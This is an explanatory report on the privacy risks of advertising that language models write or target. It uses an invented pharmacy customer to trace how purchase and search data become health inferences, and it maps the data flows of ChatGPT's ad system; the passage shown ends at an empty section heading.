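# Privacy Risks of Personalised Advertising Written or Targeted by Language Models

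## How language models personalise advertising from customer data

Personalised advertising uses information about a person to decide which ads they see or what those ads say. For example, a pet shop might email a dog-food discount to everyone who bought a lead, or a platform might pick one ad out of thousands each time somebody opens a page. Statistical models have long picked the ads, while marketers wrote them by hand, usually in a few versions for everybody. Companies now use large language models for both tasks. These programs learn from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive, so they can summarise a file, compare options or write text on request. In personalised advertising, they work with customer data such as purchases, searches, clicks and chats.

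Behavioural targeting chooses ads using a record of a person's past activity. Contextual advertising uses only what the person is reading, searching or asking now, as when a running magazine carries ads for shoes. Chat assistants give contextual advertisers more information to use. *CHO-Bench* (Zhang, Fei and Xiao, 2026) reproduces a case in which ChatGPT answered the question "How can I build muscle?" and showed an ad for high-protein meal kits, a match that needs no purchase history.

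The distinction between contextual and behavioural advertising is unclear in practice. Respondents to a consultation by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wanted to add location, interest and device data to contextual ads to make them profitable, though the ICO's *Summary of call for views* (2026) records that this blurs the boundary with behavioural ads. In its advice to government, the ICO (2026) adds that both kinds usually run on the same sites, through an automated trading system that gathers personal data to serve both. A product sheet that describes ads as "contextual" therefore gives little indication of what data the system collects.

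Advertisers usually target people in groups. A segment is a group of customers whom a company treats alike because they share recorded or predicted traits, such as "lapsed buyer" or "new parent". A custom audience is a list of identifiers, such as email addresses, that an advertiser uploads so that a platform can match them to its users. Meta's *Customer File Custom Audiences* describes how the advertiser converts each address into a hash, a fixed-length string that is always the same for a given address, and Meta compares it with hashes of the addresses it already holds. Google's *Create a Customer Match list by uploading a data file* describes a similar upload, with people staying on a list for up to 540 days. Hashing keeps readable addresses out of the file, but the platform can still identify which of its users are on the list.

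### One message, from the till to the inbox

A hypothetical pharmacy chain with 200,000 loyalty-card members (all figures for it are illustrative) wants to use a language model to write each member a weekly product email. The model would draw on members' in-store purchases, their searches on the chain's website and the marketing team's existing segment labels. The project excludes prescription records.

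The email begins with data collection. The till links each basket to a card number, and the website logs what a signed-in member searches for. The chain then profiles the member by turning those records into a description of them. European guidance on targeting separates data that people provide, such as an email address, and data that a company observes, such as a basket at the till, from inferred data, such as "probably looks after an elderly parent". Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on the Targeting of Social Media Users* describes inferred data as data that a company creates from the other two kinds.

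Then the chain selects a product to promote. For its own emails, it can simply choose from the week's offers. Zhang and colleagues describe the sequence on an advertising platform, where advertisers set budgets and bids, the platform ranks candidate ads, and an auction weighs relevance against price to decide which ad appears. After the product is selected, the message is written and sent or shown, and the chain measures whether the member opened it, clicked or bought. On the web, this is often done with a measurement pixel, which is code on an advertiser's site that reports visits or purchases to an advertising platform. Attribution, the industry's term for crediting a sale to an ad seen elsewhere, typically means linking one person's activity across sites, as the ICO explains. The results are added to the member's record and become part of later profiles.

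Real systems vary the order in which they select and write ads. *Interactor* (2026) describes a search-advertising system whose model has written ad descriptions for the main traffic since late May 2026. A preliminary ranking reduces the number of ads before the writing stage assembles titles, descriptions and images. A personalised score then picks one combination for the person searching, and only that combination goes on to the later ad ranking. Personal data can therefore determine which wording someone sees even if none of it was used to write the ad.

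### The three jobs a model can do

The clearest published example of a language model summarising a customer is in *HLLM-Creator* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2025), which includes the prompt that ByteDance engineers used for search ads on Douyin, the company's Chinese short-video app. The engineers give a model the titles of ads a user has clicked on, oldest first, and tell it to list the user's long-term and short-term interests, purchasing preferences and needs, and to suggest what to advertise. They tell it not to include anything that the user's behaviour cannot establish. One sample summary describes "urban professional women" who will pay extra for quality of life. The engineers had a model invent the sample to protect real users.

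Those written profiles helped to train the system. In live use, a model compresses up to 500 of a user's past clicks into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the user's interests. A clustering step then sorts the vectors into 256 groups. These groups are segments in the sense above, but marketers didn't name them.

Language models can also help rank ads. Zhang and colleagues test two basic methods. One converts the conversation and each ad into vectors and scores how similar they are. The other prompts a language model to rank the full list of candidate ads. Running a big model on every page view is often too slow for large platforms, so they run it beforehand. *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Reasoning-Augmented Recommendations* (2026) describes a system in which a language model predicts users' interests from profile attributes and past behaviour. A database stores the predictions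 and the model's written reasoning, and a conventional ranking model later uses the reasoning as an additional input. In a seven-day test on about 40 million users, the system raised revenue by 1.348%. The database is important for tracing customer data because it holds a paragraph of speculation about each user.

The third job is to write the message. ByteDance's system writes titles in advance, in cycles of about five hours, for the user groups that best match each ad. Where a personalised title won the slot, the click-through rate was 1.789% higher than with the next-best title. The gain is modest, but the comparison already included other AI-written titles. A model can also hold a sales conversation. *LLM-Auction* (2025) describes a research prototype that puts a user profile and the user's question into a single prompt, and the model replies with ads inside the answer. Unlike a one-off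 email, a conversation produces new data each time the customer replies. ChatGPT and Meta AI have brought this into commercial use.

### What older systems could not do

Conventional recommenders represent each user and product by an ID number and learn from interactions which IDs go together, as Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*. Such a system can work out that buyers of product 5512 tend to want product 808 without any data on what either product is. To predict a specific trait, such as a new baby in the household, a retailer had to train a separate predictor on labelled data from a few thousand customers for whom it already knew the answer.

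A retailer can ask a language model directly whether a customer is likely to have a baby. It doesn't need a labelled dataset for each trait, because the model has already learned a great deal about what people with babies buy and ask. The model can also use free text, such as search queries, product reviews and complaints to customer service, which older systems mostly reduced to keywords or ignored. Its output can be a plain description, such as "new mother, short of sleep, worried about money", which any employee can read, paste into a spreadsheet or feed to another model, unlike a vector, which means little outside the system that produced it. The accuracy of these descriptions needs to be measured separately.

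Wang and colleagues also raise the opposite possibility, that a model with broad product knowledge might personalise usefully from less behavioural data. That seems right in principle, but Douyin's 500 clicks suggest that large platforms have so far kept long histories and used the new models to get more out of them.

### One record and the prompt built from it

Here is an invented member of the pharmacy chain.

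| Field | Entry (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Card number | 0417725 |
| Name and contact | Dana R., email address on file |
| Year of birth | 1968 |
| Baskets, past 90 days | Urea foot cream (twice), seamless socks, sugar-free cough sweets, reading glasses |
| Site searches | "numb feet at night"; "metformin upset stomach" |
| Segment labels | Foot care, repeat buyer; Responds to discounts |

A developer in a hurry might build this prompt from it:

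> Write a friendly email of no more than 80 words for a pharmacy chain. Recommend one of this week's offers and make it feel personal. The customer is Dana, born in 1968. Recent purchases: urea foot cream (twice), seamless socks, sugar-free cough sweets, reading glasses. Recent searches: "numb feet at night", "metformin upset stomach". Segments: Foot care, repeat buyer; Responds to discounts. Offers: foot cream, 20% off; vitamin D, two for one; sun lotion, half price.

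The prompt omits the card number, surname and email address, because the mailing software can add the address afterwards, but everything that makes the record sensitive is still there. Although the project excluded prescriptions and no field mentions diabetes, the prompt still contains health information. It mentions metformin, a common diabetes drug, and numb feet, a familiar complication of the disease.

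### How the data gets in, and how long it stays

The simplest of four ways to give a model customer data is to paste the customer's record into the prompt. The model uses the record only for that reply, and its weights, the numbers set during training, do not change. However, the input usually passes through the provider's interface to the provider's machines, where the provider may log both the input and the response, according to *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025), an expert report commissioned by the European Data Protection Board.

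Retrieval means fetching stored records and placing them in the model's input when a request arrives. The pharmacy might keep all its baskets in a searchable store and have software fetch the relevant ones. With saved memory, the software keeps notes or earlier conversations between sessions and adds them to the model's input later. In fine-tuning, the company trains an existing model further on its own examples, which changes the model's weights rather than its input. ByteDance trained its title writer on about 650,000 examples drawn from users' click logs.

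How long the data stays depends on the provider and the contract. OpenAI's *Your data* gives these default periods for companies that reach its models through the programming interface:

| Route | What OpenAI keeps by default |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Prompts and responses in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days; one common interface also stores responses for at least 30 days |
| Retrieval | The searchable store, until the company deletes it; the retrieved text also enters the prompt |
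| Saved memory | Stored conversations, until the company deletes them |
| Fine-tuning | Uploaded files and training jobs, until the company deletes them |

OpenAI does not train its own models on this data unless the company opts in, and approved companies can have their content kept out of the logs. Even for approved companies, stored conversations, searchable stores and fine-tuning files persist. Because the pharmacy sends a weekly email and logs are kept for 30 days, the provider may hold four or five successive versions of Dana's prompt at any moment, and between about 800,000 and a million prompts for the whole membership.

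The table leaves out the model's weights. Deleting a training file does not change a model that has already learned from it, and the model may have memorised parts of the file, meaning that it retains specific records and may later reproduce them. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Privacy*, report that fine-tuned models leak more about their training records than models that have had only general training, since fine-tuning sets are small and the training often passes over them several times. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output of a computation, can reduce this leakage but somewhat lowers the model's quality. Removing one customer's data after training is harder. Full retraining is prohibitively expensive, and Wang and colleagues consider cheaper methods that anyone could verify to be underexplored.

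### Four privacy failures

Four failures are worth distinguishing because fixing one may not fix the others. For example, the pharmacy could delete its logs every night and still send Dana an email that embarrasses her.

By a leak, most people mean the disclosure of a stored record. For example, another member's email might mention Dana's socks, or an outsider might extract her basket from a retrieval store or a fine-tuned model. Membership inference is a weaker form of leak, in which someone works out whether a particular person's record was among the data a model was given. This can still be harmful if the data covers only customers who buy for one illness, because being in it suggests that the person, or someone they shop for, has that illness.

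Attribute inference means working out a fact about a person, such as a health condition, from data that does not state it, and it can happen without a leak. If the model's profile of Dana reads "likely type 2 diabetes", the chain now holds a health claim that she never made. EU law gives its strongest protection to special category data, which includes data about health, religion, political opinion and sexual orientation. The claim may also be false, because doctors also prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome, and Dana may have been searching on her husband's behalf.

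Customer data goes to other companies in normal operation. The prompt goes to the model's provider, the hashed list to a social network, and the pixel's report to an advertising platform. Meta accepts loyalty-card numbers as identifiers and does not require advertisers to hash them. Since September 2025 it has been rolling out blocks on audiences that suggest a specific health condition, and it gives diabetes as an example. It is unclear whether the blocks would apply to the audience "Foot care, repeat buyer". Client-side processing avoids some transfers to other companies by running on the customer's own device, so the raw records never go to a server.

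A personalised message can expose private information even when no outsider has access to the customer data. For example, a colleague could read the subject line "Dana, foot care matters with diabetes" on a phone left on a shared desk. ByteDance's prompt for writing titles bans any mention of the user's age or location, but it also instructs the model to highlight the user in the first half of the title. Banning certain words also doesn't stop the choice of product from revealing private information. Emails offering Dana foot cream every week for three months can suggest a diabetes diagnosis even if the subject lines never mention it.

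## Deciding how much personal data a message needs

The draft prompt for Dana contained nearly everything the pharmacy knew about her, mainly because the data was available. A more careful developer would start with a message that uses no customer data, then add data only where a test shows that doing so increases sales. The main options are contextual ads, ads aimed at broad segments and ads based on individual records.

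On the pharmacy's website, a contextual ad would show foot cream to someone searching for it. An email has no page or search around it, so the nearest equivalent is one message for everybody, based on the season and the week's offers.

| Choice | What the model receives | What this exposes | Evidence needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual, or one message for all | The current page or query; for an email, only the offers | The current query, if there is one | None: this is the starting point |
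| Broad segments | A segment's name and the offers | A label for each member, and whatever it suggests | More sales than the best single message |
| Individual records | One member's baskets, searches and labels | The whole record, plus anything the model infers from it | Enough extra sales over the best segment messages to cover the costs and risks |

Contextual ads can still expose sensitive information, since a search for "numb feet at night" concerns health even if the website doesn't keep it. In chat assistants, advertisers who bid on individual questions may see what people ask. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that advertisers instead bid in advance on broad "genres", such as hotels or airlines. The platform then estimates how well each genre fits each gap in an answer where an ad could go. Advertisers never receive the conversation,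 though the platform still processes all of it. Targeting is somewhat less precise, because a budget airline's bid is the same whether the reader is planning a business trip or a cheap family holiday.

With twelve segments, the model writes twelve emails and the mailing software sends each member the one for their segment, so no member's record enters a prompt. The segments still need care, because a label such as "foot care, repeat buyer" suggests a health problem, and a segment of four people is close to an individual record.

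Many companies adopt a language model and start personalising at the same time. If sales then rise, they can't tell whether the customer data helped or the emails were better written. A fair test of the data would split customers at random, use the same model and offers for both groups, personalise the emails for only one group, and compare sales.

### Ads matched to personality

In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) tested ads aimed at two of the Big Five traits that psychologists often use to describe personality, openness (roughly an appetite for new ideas) and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel overwhelmed). They asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to write a one-line phone ad for people with each trait, and took human-written equivalents from earlier research. Each of 400 participants in the United States rated one of the four ads on five-point scales,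 picked a favourite from all four, then completed a personality questionnaire.

The model's openness ad did better with people high in openness. They rated both its appeal and their intention to buy at 4.14, compared with 3.71 and 3.69 among other participants. Both differences were statistically significant. The neuroticism ad scored lower for intention to buy among the people it targeted (3.77) than among others (4.15), though that difference could be due to chance. The model's ads performed about as well as those written by people.

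This is weaker evidence for personalisation than it seems, because the researchers compared different people's ratings of the same ad, and nobody saw an untargeted ad. People high in openness may simply like ads for new phones more than other people do.

In another study, the same researchers tested ads that used no information about the viewer. They showed 800 people pairs of complete ads, with images, one made by humans and one by AI. Both ads in a pair used the same persuasion technique: expert authority, popularity with other buyers, rational argument or scarcity. Participants preferred the AI ad 59.1% of the time. The lead was largest for authority, at 63.0%, and almost disappeared for scarcity, at 51.5%. The two studies used different models and measures, so their results can't show that better writing beats personality matching, but they show that an ad can improve without personal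 data.

### Personal data compared with better writing

The largest experiment to separate the effect of personalisation from that of other persuasive methods was about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models, most of which tried to change their minds about a political issue. The researchers personalised conversations by giving some models the person's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and by training others on data that also covered traits such as age, gender and party. Personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points on average, and no personalisation method added more than one point. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive. However, the methods that made models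 more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, which would be a serious problem in a pharmacy's advertising.

Shopping differs from politics because a purchase record can indicate what someone needs as well as how to talk to them. Charity appeals are a little closer to shopping, since people part with money. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments in which a total of 1,300 Americans each divided a ten-cent bonus between themselves and six charities. Participants read a short post for each charity. Some posts were suited to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and some were suited to a different sort of person.

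Posts by GPT-4.5 raised more on average than posts by human writers in both experiments, receiving 14.2% of the bonus against 12.7% in the first and 13.3% against 10.5% in the second. Correctly tailored posts raised more than generic ones only in the second experiment, 13.7% against 11.1%. In that experiment, readers rated the persuasiveness of the model's correctly tailored posts at 4.93 out of 7, its generic posts at 4.94 and its wrongly tailored posts at 4.55. A wrong guess may therefore reduce a message's persuasiveness more than a right guess increases it. For example, an email about Dana's own feet would be a wrong guess if she was searching on her husband's behalf.

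Other research is mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it knew demographic details about the other person, while other large studies found that targeting added little to a strong generic prompt. Companies also cannot assume that a model will write better than their marketers. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of an overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people. But a company can test whether better writing helps without using any customer data.

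### Clicks and sales from real customers

The best field evidence on using individual records comes from a WhatsApp experiment. Kapoor and Kumar (2025), in *Frontiers*, randomly sent customers of an Indian seller of eco-friendly products a personalised AI-generated video, a personalised image or a generic video. The personalised ads drew on each customer's purchase history, and a typical video greeted the customer by name and suggested a product related to an earlier purchase. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?* (2025), the experiment covered 21,328 customers, and the personalised video raised click-through by 6.5 percentage points over the generic video and 9.4 points over the personalised image. The generic video beat the personalised image by about three points, so the format mattered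 as well as the personal data.

That is a large gain, but the experiment had no group that received segment-level messages, which is the comparison the pharmacy needs. Its messages encouraged existing buyers to try another product, lapsed customers to return, and people who had never bought to switch brands. A company could send those three messages to three segments, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain required each customer's own record. The researchers also measured clicks after a single message, and the novelty may wear off.

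*How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain from tailoring ads on Meta's platforms to women, men, young adults or older adults in the UK. The models' broadly appealing ads did about as well. Among people aged 55 and over, 14% of those who saw an ad with tone and language adapted to them interacted with it, against 19% for the broad ad. Each version reached only about 500 to 800 people, so the test could have missed a gain of a few percentage points. Meta's algorithm also chose which people within each test group saw an ad, so differences in engagement don't reflect the wording alone.

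Sales data suggest that retailers can gain a good deal from AI without individual records. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments at a large international online retailer. The largest increase in sales, 16.3%, came from a chatbot that answered questions before purchase, compared with a notice that no help was available. AI in advertising had no detectable effect on sales. Improving product descriptions and the interpretation of search queries raised sales by roughly 2–3%, and neither inherently requires a shopper's history.

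The retailer also tested push messages on 13.7 million people. Most of the control group received one of about 2,000 messages written by staff, while about 40% of the treatment group received AI-written messages, in nearly 2.7 million versions. Across the whole test, about 2% of people clicked and 0.2% bought something that day. The test can't isolate the value of personal data because it changed both the writer and the variety of messages.

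Companies can also use aggregate results to improve the text of their ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an ad-writing model that learned from ads' aggregate click-through rates and that Meta tested with about 35,000 advertisers. Live comparisons of AI and human ads have produced varying results. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports a 19% higher click-through rate for fully AI-generated ads on Google's display network. AdNews' *Study* (2026) reports that, in research commissioned by the ad company Taboola, AI ads had a slightly higher raw click-through rate than human ads but performed about equally under the strictest statistical controls.

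### The advertisers' case

People see ads whether or not companies personalise them, and irrelevant ads waste the reader's attention and the seller's money. New parents would probably rather see ads for nappies than for denture cleaner. A small seller that finds its few likely customers can compete with a large brand that can afford to advertise to everybody.

Some evidence suggests that better matching also serves shoppers. Fang and colleagues found that AI raised sales mainly because more people bought something, not because buyers spent more. Returns and customer ratings did not worsen, and newer and less active customers benefited most. Tailored ads can also be cheaper to run. In the Meta test, the best tailored ad for young adults cost €0.10 per interaction, compared with €0.13 for the broad ad.

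Ads also pay for services that many people couldn't or wouldn't buy. Xu and colleagues cite more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and over 50 million consumer subscribers, which suggests that more than nine in ten users don't pay for a subscription. They also note that Google earned more than $260 billion from advertising in 2024. A 1% increase would add $2.6 billion a year, so a platform has good reason to seek gains too small for most experiments to detect. A platform that gave up this revenue might show more ads, charge more people or offer a weaker free service, and those least able to pay would lose most.

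This is a strong argument for advertising, but it supports using individual records only to the extent that ads based on them earn more than ads based on context or segments. It is most convincing for platforms that choose among thousands of ads for hundreds of millions of people. A pharmacy that emails its own customers has much less to gain, and its emails don't fund a free service.

### What customers accept

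Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that drew inferences about 18 regular ChatGPT users from their chat histories. The participants rated 215 of these inferences and were mostly curious rather than upset. Their average comfort was about 4 out of 5, though 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Comfort depended heavily on who would use the information. It averaged 3.75 for the chat platform improving its own replies, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside services that would act on the inference.

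Accurate inferences could still be unwelcome. Participants rated 166 inferences as accurate but thought 23 of them were not useful for the system to know. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no need for it to remember family or emotional matters. Participants were also much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them (1.74 on average) than with intrusive inferences they expected (3.17). Dana probably expects the pharmacy to know that she bought foot cream, but she may not expect it to combine that purchase with a search about metformin and conclude that she has diabetes. The group was small and unusually familiar with AI, and people who strongly dislike such inferences may not have volunteered.

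Leaving out sensitive data may preserve trust. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 450 people use an AI agent that spoke for them in a group chat about work or family travel. Some agents could use all the personal information the participant had supplied, some only what the participant was willing to share, and some none. Full access raised privacy concerns and lowered trust and willingness to use the agent. Participants trusted agents limited to approved information, and were willing to use them, about as much as agents with none. The effects of full access were weaker when the agent acted independently but asked for approval before sending anything sensitive. Advertising is a different setting, but the pharmacy could offer similar control by letting members tick the topics they want to hear about.

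Some objections to ads in chat answers have little to do with personal data. In April 2025, Xu and colleagues surveyed 48 people, of whom 64.6% called such ads unacceptable and 4.2% acceptable. The most common worry in their written answers was that hidden ads would influence them without their noticing. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) explains that chat makes this easier because shoppers can scroll past a sponsored search result, but a model can build its sales pitch into what looks like impartial advice. The survey is only a rough guide, since even a random sample of 48 would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. More than half the respondents also expected these ads within a year, so many were probably judging something they had not yet seen.

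People's stated preferences can also differ from their behaviour. El Fraihi and colleagues surveyed 800 people about the ads from their live test. Men, women and young adults most often preferred the broad ad, yet it got no more engagement than the tailored ones on Meta's platforms. Older adults thought their peers would prefer the ad with adapted language, which had reduced engagement.

Behaviour is also an imperfect guide to acceptance. Clicking on a foot-cream ad doesn't mean Dana approves of how the company chose it, and she can't object to an inference she never sees. *Experience and the Demand for Ad Personalization* (2026) describes a registered browser experiment designed to study whether people's preferences about personalised ads change after they try different settings.

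### The pharmacy's decision

The pharmacy chain can estimate what individual records would add before it sends any to a model. Every figure in this example is invented. Suppose the same model writes all the emails, an average purchase is €15, and the chain keeps 30% of that as gross profit.

| Weekly result for 200,000 members (illustrative) | One email for all | Broad segments | Individual records |
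|---|---|---|---|
| Share of members who buy | 1.00% | 1.10% | 1.122% |
| Purchases | 2,000 | 2,200 | 2,244 |
| Sales | €30,000 | €33,000 | €33,660 |
| Gross profit | €9,000 | €9,900 | €10,098 |

Segments add €900 a week in gross profit, or €46,800 a year, and the chain already has the labels. Individual records raise purchases by another 2%, close to the 1.789% rise in clicks that ByteDance got from personalised titles. This adds €198 a week in gross profit, or about €10,300 a year. Suppose also that writing 200,000 separate emails a week costs €5,200 a year, and that leak testing, deletion requests and legal review cost another €40,000. The chain would lose about €34,900 a year by using individual records instead of segments. If 1% of members also unsubscribed because the emails felt intrusive, that would cancel about half of the extra gross profit.

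To cover these costs, emails based on individual records would have to produce about 8.8% more purchases than emails based on segments. The chain could test for a gain of that size by sending roughly 190,000 emails to each of two randomly chosen groups, which would take about two weeks of mailings. Reliably detecting a 2% gain would take about 3.6 million emails per group, or about 36 weeks. If the chain can't find a gain in a trial of reasonable length, any gain is probably too small to pay for the data.

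A profitable result wouldn't settle the question either. With a 15% gain, using individual records would earn the chain about €32,000 a year after costs, or 16 cents per member. To earn that, the chain would send each member's purchases and searches to an outside provider 52 times a year. The chain can also use this comparison when it considers its duty under European law to use no more personal data than it needs.

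The pharmacy also has only three offers a week, so a model that picks the best one for Dana only saves her from reading two short lines. Individual records would be more useful to a shop that had to choose from thousands of products. On these figures, the chain should use broad segments, drop the label "Foot care, repeat buyer" and include all three offers in every email. Dana would get the version for people who respond to discounts, with foot cream listed alongside the vitamin D and sun lotion.

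## Tracing customer data through the advertising systems in use

The pharmacy keeps members' records out of the model's prompts by writing its emails for broad segments, but customer data can leave the company in other ways. If the pharmacy also advertises in a chat assistant, it may upload customer lists, install tracking code on its website and report purchases to the platform. A data-flow map lists each such transfer in its own row, which gives the source of the data, the identifier that ties it to a person, the recipient, the purpose, how long the recipient keeps the data, and what the customer can do, if anything, to stop the transfer.

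For the segment emails, one row describes the prompt. The marketing team sends a segment name and the week's offers to the model's provider, which uses them to write an email and typically keeps them in its logs for up to 30 days. The prompt contains no identifier, so members don't need an off switch. Another row describes the mailing company, which receives every member's email address and segment, with the unsubscribe link as the off switch. This row is easy to forget because it involves no AI, but the mailing company receives far more personal data than the model does.

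Whoever draws the map should write "unknown" where they can't find an answer, and note whether each entry comes from a company's documents or from someone who watched the network traffic. They should also date each entry, because ad platforms change their practices within months.

### A map of ChatGPT's advertising

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. Zoltan (2026), in *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?*, reports that they have been available in 89 countries since 21 October. They appear below answers, with a label, for adults on the Free and Go plans. This is the map as of December 2026:

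| Data and source | Identifier | Recipient | Purpose | Retention | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current chat, from the user | ChatGPT account, if signed in | OpenAI | Choosing the ad | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Only by avoiding ads altogether |
| Past chats and memories, from the user | ChatGPT account | OpenAI | Personalising the ad | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | "Past chats and memory" or "Personalize ads" |
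| Ads viewed, clicked or hidden, from the user | ChatGPT account | OpenAI; advertisers get totals | Personalising and measuring ads | Up to 30 days after the user deletes ads data | "Personalize ads", for personalisation only |
| Context hints, from the advertiser | None | OpenAI | Matching ads to chats | Unknown, but no customer data | None |
| Custom audience, from the advertiser | Email address, phone number or Android advertising ID | OpenAI | Including or excluding people, or changing bids | File: usually up to 24 hours. Resulting audience: unknown | Unclear |
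| Purchases and page visits, from the advertiser | Click code, hashed contact details, cookies | OpenAI | Crediting sales to ads and improving ad selection | Cookies: up to 30 or 365 days. Purchase data: unknown | For the pixel, the shop's consent banner |
| Cookie IDs and email addresses, from OpenAI | The same | OpenAI's marketing partners | Advertising OpenAI's own products elsewhere | Unknown | "Marketing Privacy" |

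ChatGPT always uses the current chat and the user's general location and language to choose ads. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, personalised ads can also draw on past chats, memories and the user's reactions to earlier ads. Zoltan reports that personalisation is on by default where OpenAI offers it. Users can exclude only past chats and memory, or turn off personalisation completely. They will still see ads unless they buy a Plus or higher plan, accept lower usage limits on the Free plan, or open a Temporary Chat.

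OpenAI does not yet offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) or Switzerland. Its *Europe privacy policy* requires consent for personalised ads. It also describes "generic" ads, which are contextual and use the current chat, location, time of day and device type.

Advertisers influence the match through context hints, which OpenAI's *Create Ad Groups for ChatGPT* defines as descriptions of the conversations, topics or keywords for which a product may be relevant. These hints don't work like exact keywords. A hint such as "people planning a walking holiday" contains no customer data, so it is the least intrusive way to aim an ad in ChatGPT.

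OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* (2026) cover optional tools that write or adapt ads, including by tailoring them to the user's conversation, so the advertiser may not have written the ad that appears. OpenAI bars advertisers from setting up these tools to reveal, infer or imply access to non-public information about a user. An ad containing the phrase "since your feet go numb at night" would break that rule.

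The last row of the map has a separate switch that many people will miss. OpenAI also advertises its own products on other companies' sites, and gives the example of showing a free user an ad for the Pro plan. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default*, the company told users in April 2026 that it shares limited data, such as cookie IDs and email addresses, with advertising partners to do this. The magazine WIRED found the setting already on in two free accounts but not for paying users. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company doesn't share chat content with these partners. Turning off "Personalize ads" doesn't stop this sharing, which has its own switch under "Data Controls".

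### How chats can select ads that advertisers never see

OpenAI tells users that their chats help select the ads they see, but that advertisers don't see the chats. Both statements can be true because OpenAI matches ads to chats on its own systems. The advertiser sends OpenAI an ad, a maximum bid and some context hints. When a user asks a question, OpenAI compares the conversation with the eligible ads. It then runs what OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics* calls a relevance-weighted, second-price auction, so the winner's price depends on the competition. The user sees the winning ad, and the advertiser gets reports of total views, clicks, spending and sales.

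OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of someone researching recipes, who might see an ad for meal kits. The meal-kit company learns that its ad got another view, but not who saw it or what they wanted to cook.

The promise concerns only advertisers, so OpenAI's ad system may still use the chat. An advertiser can also learn about a chat when a user clicks its ad, because it can add labels to the link that identify the campaign. If the pharmacy ran an ad only for conversations about sore feet, it could guess what most of the people who clicked had been discussing. The advertiser also sees any messages a user sends it through an ad.

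### Custom audiences and 404 Media's test

An advertiser can also target people it already knows. In October 2026, the technology news site 404 Media bought two ads in ChatGPT to see how the targeting worked. *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026) describes the ads, which warned users that ChatGPT wasn't private and linked to the site's report on contractors who read users' chats. In the context hints, 404 Media asked to reach people discussing privacy, AI or current technology.

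Cox found that OpenAI also accepted custom audiences made up of email addresses or phone numbers, readable or hashed, or of Android advertising IDs, which are unique identifiers on Android phones. OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* confirms this. An advertiser can show ads only to people in a custom audience, exclude them, or multiply its bid for them by a factor from 0.1 to 10.

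An advertiser can use a customer list to include people or change bids only if the list matches at least 25,000 users. If 40% of the pharmacy chain's 200,000 members used ChatGPT with the email address they gave the chain, the full list would match 80,000 users, enough for an inclusion campaign. The chain's twelve segments would average about 6,700 matches each, so it could use an average segment only to exclude people. OpenAI also advises against using custom audiences in campaigns aimed at the European Economic Area or Switzerland, which would rule them out for the chain's EU customers for now.

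The minimum doesn't limit what an advertiser can upload, only how it can use the list, so an advertiser that uploads 300 names to exclude them has still sent those names to OpenAI. The rules have changed since the July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*, which required 25,000 matches for every use, including exclusion, and did not accept Android IDs. Small audiences can also leak information about the people in them, which a later section covers.

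OpenAI told Cox that it deletes uploaded files after processing, usually within 24 hours, and that being on a list doesn't by itself cause an ad to appear. OpenAI's Ads Manager doesn't show advertisers which individuals matched. But advertisers can still use the audience and add or remove members after the file is deleted, so OpenAI must keep some record of who is in it. Cox also asked whether OpenAI hashes readable addresses when they arrive, as Meta does. OpenAI repeated that advertisers may upload readable or hashed addresses, which didn't answer the question, so the pharmacy should hash any list before uploading it.

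It is unclear whether users can opt out of being targeted through uploaded customer lists. Dellinger (2026), in *Here's How ChatGPT Is Targeting You With Ads*, notes that the personalisation setting mentions past chats, activity and preferences, but not uploaded lists. OpenAI did not respond to his request for details. It advises against using custom audiences where personalisation is unavailable, which suggests that it considers them a form of personalisation. The setting may therefore cover them, but this is only an inference.

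OpenAI's terms also restrict what advertisers may upload. A list must come from the advertiser's own customers, not from a data broker, and it must not contain data about health, religion, politics, financial distress or other sensitive matters. A file named "Foot care, repeat buyers" might break that rule even if it contains only hashed email addresses, because everyone on it has bought foot-care products.

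### Why a hashed email address still identifies someone

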